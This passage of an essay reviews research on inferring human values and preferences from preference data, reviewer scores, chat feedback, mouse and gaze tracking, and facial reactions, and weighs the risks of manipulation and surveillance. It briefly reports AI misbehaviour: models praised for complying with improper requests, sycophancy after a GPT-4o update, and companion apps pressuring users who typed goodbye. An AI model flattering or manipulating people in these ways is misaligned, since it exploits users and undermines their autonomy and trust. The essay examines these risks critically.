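In *Value Imprint* (2024), Obi, Pant and colleagues at Purdue University tried to find out which values developers put into models through preference data. They drew up seven categories of values from the philosophical literature. Five people then labelled 6,501 examples from a dataset released by Anthropic, each consisting of a user's messages and a model's replies. On a trial set of 200 examples, the labellers agreed well, scoring 0.85 where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers used the labels to train a classifier, which was about 80% accurate, and ran it on three whole datasets.

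| Share of examples | OpenAI WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 | Anthropic, preferred replies | Anthropic, rejected replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 78.17% | 66.56% | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information seeking | 5.67% | 26.45% | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 0.04% | 0.17% | 1.76% | 1.76% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets favour information and usefulness over social and civic values. They worry that models trained on this data will handle empathy or justice poorly.

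The last two columns suggest instead that the classifier mainly measured what the conversations were about. Raters preferred one set of Anthropic's replies and rejected the other, yet the two sets have almost identical values. One example labelled "information seeking" is a question about where to get a flu vaccination, which could have been answered considerately or brusquely. A reward model learns from the difference between preferred and rejected replies, so it can learn little about what people want from a value that is equally common in both.

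For the other two datasets, the analysis ignored people's preferences. It used the first of the two answers to each WebGPT question, regardless of which one the rater preferred, and the only answer to each Alpaca instruction. The results still show that some topics are rare, so a reward model will have had few examples of them to learn from. Obi notes, in The Next Web's *Research shows AI datasets have human values blind spots* (2025), that the companies may no longer use these versions of the datasets.

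A few individual examples are more informative than the totals. When a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, the rater preferred a reply that suggested changing the definition of a woman. The rater may have disliked both replies and chosen the less bad one, but a comparison doesn't record that.

### Standards that reviewers apply but don't state

People sometimes leave evidence of standards they don't state. Reviewers score scientific papers and write comments to justify the scores, so researchers can check whether the comments explain the scores. For *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected reviews of 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences, mostly in computer science.

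Researchers gave a language model pairs of papers with clearly different scores and had it suggest why one had scored higher. The model then checked each suggestion against 5,000 pairs and made new suggestions for the pairs it couldn't yet explain. For comparison, the researchers also asked the model what makes a paper strong without showing it any papers, and its answers were mostly about rigour. After seeing the pairs, it put much more weight on storytelling and on how a paper connects to other work.

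| Group of explanations | Model's weight before seeing papers | Model's weight after seeing papers | Share of reviewers' comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five that gained most, such as storytelling | 15% | 61% | 21% |
| The five that lost most, such as rigour | 68% | 17% | 50% |

The qualities reviewers mentioned correlated moderately with the model's initial ideas about good science (0.49) but not with the explanations that fitted the scores (−0.14). The qualities they praised or criticised explained only 6% of the variation in their scores. Bao and colleagues conclude that reviewers reward good storytelling without saying so.

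The evidence about storytelling is weaker than the evidence that comments explain scores poorly, because a language model inferred the hidden standard, mainly from summaries written by another model. A summary preserves a paper's framing better than the details of a proof, though the researchers report that judgments based on full papers were similar. They also report that 20 explanations covered 97% of the pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because five independent explanations would cover as many if each fitted half of all pairs by chance.

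Even so, this is a promising way to study tacit standards, because it combines what people said with what they decided. In the earlier example, that would mean having a transcript of the friend saying yes and a record of whether they turned up on Saturday.

### Learning from what users type next

Chatbot users often react to an answer in their next message, for example by rephrasing the question or pointing out a mistake. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in just over 100 real conversations. More than half of these messages contained feedback. Nearly all of it was negative, so chat logs contain little evidence of when users are satisfied.

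The rare praise was also a poor guide to good behaviour. Messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers found that users tended to praise a model for going along with improper requests. Training a model to earn praise could therefore make it less safe.

An automatic detector found only about 36% of the feedback when it had to check every message in a conversation, and about 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. The researchers then tested whether feedback could improve a small model, Vicuna 7B, by training it on old answers that GPT-4o mini had rewritten. These are the scores on two benchmarks after training on one of the conversation collections.

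| Training material | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (longer, detailed requests) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Random answers, rewritten from scratch | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Criticised answers, rewritten from scratch | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Criticised answers, rewritten using the criticism | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the content of the criticism gave the best result on short questions and the worst on detailed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training with written feedback, describes a similar risk, that models may learn to follow criticism even when it is wrong.

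Someone also has to decide what an ambiguous message means. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) instructs a language model to classify users' reactions, counting simply moving on to the next stage as positive and leaning towards negative if a message sounds neutral. These rules may be sensible for the task, but they came from the designers, not from data showing that people who move on are satisfied.

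### Learning from mouse movements and faces

How people behave while they read can also indicate what they prefer. Chang and colleagues paid online workers to question chatbots about unfamiliar topics. With the workers' consent, software recorded their mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. A reward model that saw only the text predicted which of two answers a worker preferred 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%.

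Mouse data was more useful than gaze data. Accuracy fell from 64% to 63% without gaze data and to 61% without mouse data. When the researchers used the predictions to train eight small language models, mouse data without gaze data gave the largest improvement, and adding gaze data nearly halved it. This may be because webcam eye tracking is imprecise, whereas readers have to scroll to finish a long answer. The method relies on people spending more time on answers they like, but they may also spend more time on answers they find confusing, which would help explain the modest accuracy.

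Facial reactions can carry information about what someone wants, but other people find them surprisingly hard to read. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score, so the researchers knew what the viewers wanted.

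Six of the researchers then watched the faces alongside a disguised version of the game and tried to rank the three events. Only one did reliably better than chance. A neural network trained on the recordings also beat chance, and in a live test with new viewers it did better than random driving in 9 of 10 sessions.

This set-up is close to inverse reinforcement learning, because the system infers a hidden reward function from people's reactions. The set-up avoids much of the under-determination problem by first collecting reactions from people whose goals are known. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly matched 498 people's facial expressions to the buttons they pressed to approve or disapprove. Both approaches are harder to apply to the friend, because nobody can fix in advance how much the friend wants to help.

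People's reactions are also harder to interpret in everyday life than in a laboratory where they have only one thing to watch. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people using it. People reacted visibly or audibly to all but one of the robot's 43 errors, but they also reacted to their phones and to each other. They laughed after 35% of the errors, but in 33% of the sessions they laughed when the robot had made no error, so a robot that treated every laugh as a sign of an error would often be wrong.

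Models detect reactions better in people they have trained on. *Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, 2025) found this using a camera worn around the neck, which recorded people's faces as they watched videos of mishaps. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) also reports success with people its models had trained on, but it didn't test new people. A system that had watched the friend for months might learn what their hesitation means, though it's unclear whether anyone would want it to.

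### Do models lack knowledge or the right objective?

Many results suggest that models have learned a good deal about human values but that developers haven't trained them to act on it. Models predict average ratings of everyday norms very accurately. Voice systems can detect that a caller is crying and still end the call. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update.

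If objectives are the main problem, changing what developers reward should help even without more text about social life. A little extra training worked well in the experiments on taarof and on clarifying questions, and neither needed a new corpus of conversations.

But developers also build objectives from records of human behaviour. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback used for GPT-4o came from a small minority of users, and it left out any doubts they didn't express with a button. More novels in pretraining probably wouldn't have prevented the problem, but a fuller record of how people felt about the answers might have. The objection therefore shifts much of the worry from pretraining text to feedback data. It also doesn't cover cases where models' knowledge itself seems poor, such as how norms differ between 90 societies.

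### Should systems learn habits or explicit norms?

Habits can be bad. People let cruelty pass because they are afraid, and reviewers may favour a good story over a careful experiment. A system that learned these habits perfectly would reproduce them. People often write down a norm because ordinary practice falls short of it. The taught standard of sexual consent, for example, is rightly stricter than what many couples do.

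Bao and colleagues want to use models to expose unwritten rules so that institutions can debate and revise them. They argue that hidden rules favour insiders, such as researchers at elite institutions who already know how to frame a paper. Critics might object that people will game any rule once it is public, but Bao and colleagues answer that this would only prove the rule needs correcting. That goes too far, since people can game good rules too. But keeping a rule secret doesn't stop insiders from gaming it.

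As with consent, a system that follows explicit norms still has to recognise tacit signals such as hesitation. A written rule has no effect until developers train and test for it, and OpenAI concluded after the GPT-4o episode that stating its goals wasn't enough. Someone must also choose the norms, and OpenAI acknowledged that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

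The peer-review study shows why developers would have to distinguish explicit norms from habits. A model trained to predict review scores might learn to reward storytelling, and anyone who read only the comments would think it was rewarding rigour.

### Manipulation and surveillance

A system that detects reluctance can offer the friend a way out, or it can push harder just as the friend is about to give in. Cui and colleagues warn that companies could record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without consent and use the recordings to make the messages more persuasive. Chang and colleagues worry that their own results will encourage companies to secretly track mouse and eye movements.

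Keeping models ignorant of tacit signals would be weak protection against manipulation, which often doesn't require them. Companion apps pressured users who had typed a goodbye, and AI persuaded people through text alone. Models have also read so much about hesitation and guilt that developers could hardly remove this knowledge. The objection is much stronger against collecting new data. A camera that records someone's frowns gives a company information about that particular person, which novels don't contain, and people may be unable to hide these reactions even if they want to.

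Surveillance could also make the data less reliable. Cui and colleagues point out that people who know a system is adapting to their reactions may change those reactions to influence it. For example, a customer who learns that frowning brings a discount will frown more. The most reliable data would then come from people who didn't know they were being watched, but collecting data this way is the hardest to justify.

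Asking people what they want avoids most of these problems, but frequent requests for feedback can annoy users, and someone who agreed to something out of politeness may confirm it for the same reason. A system could instead use a hesitation only as a reason to ask one question, without storing the hesitation or using it to predict what would persuade the person. Users would still have to trust the company to follow these limits, because they couldn't tell from the question what else the system had recorded.
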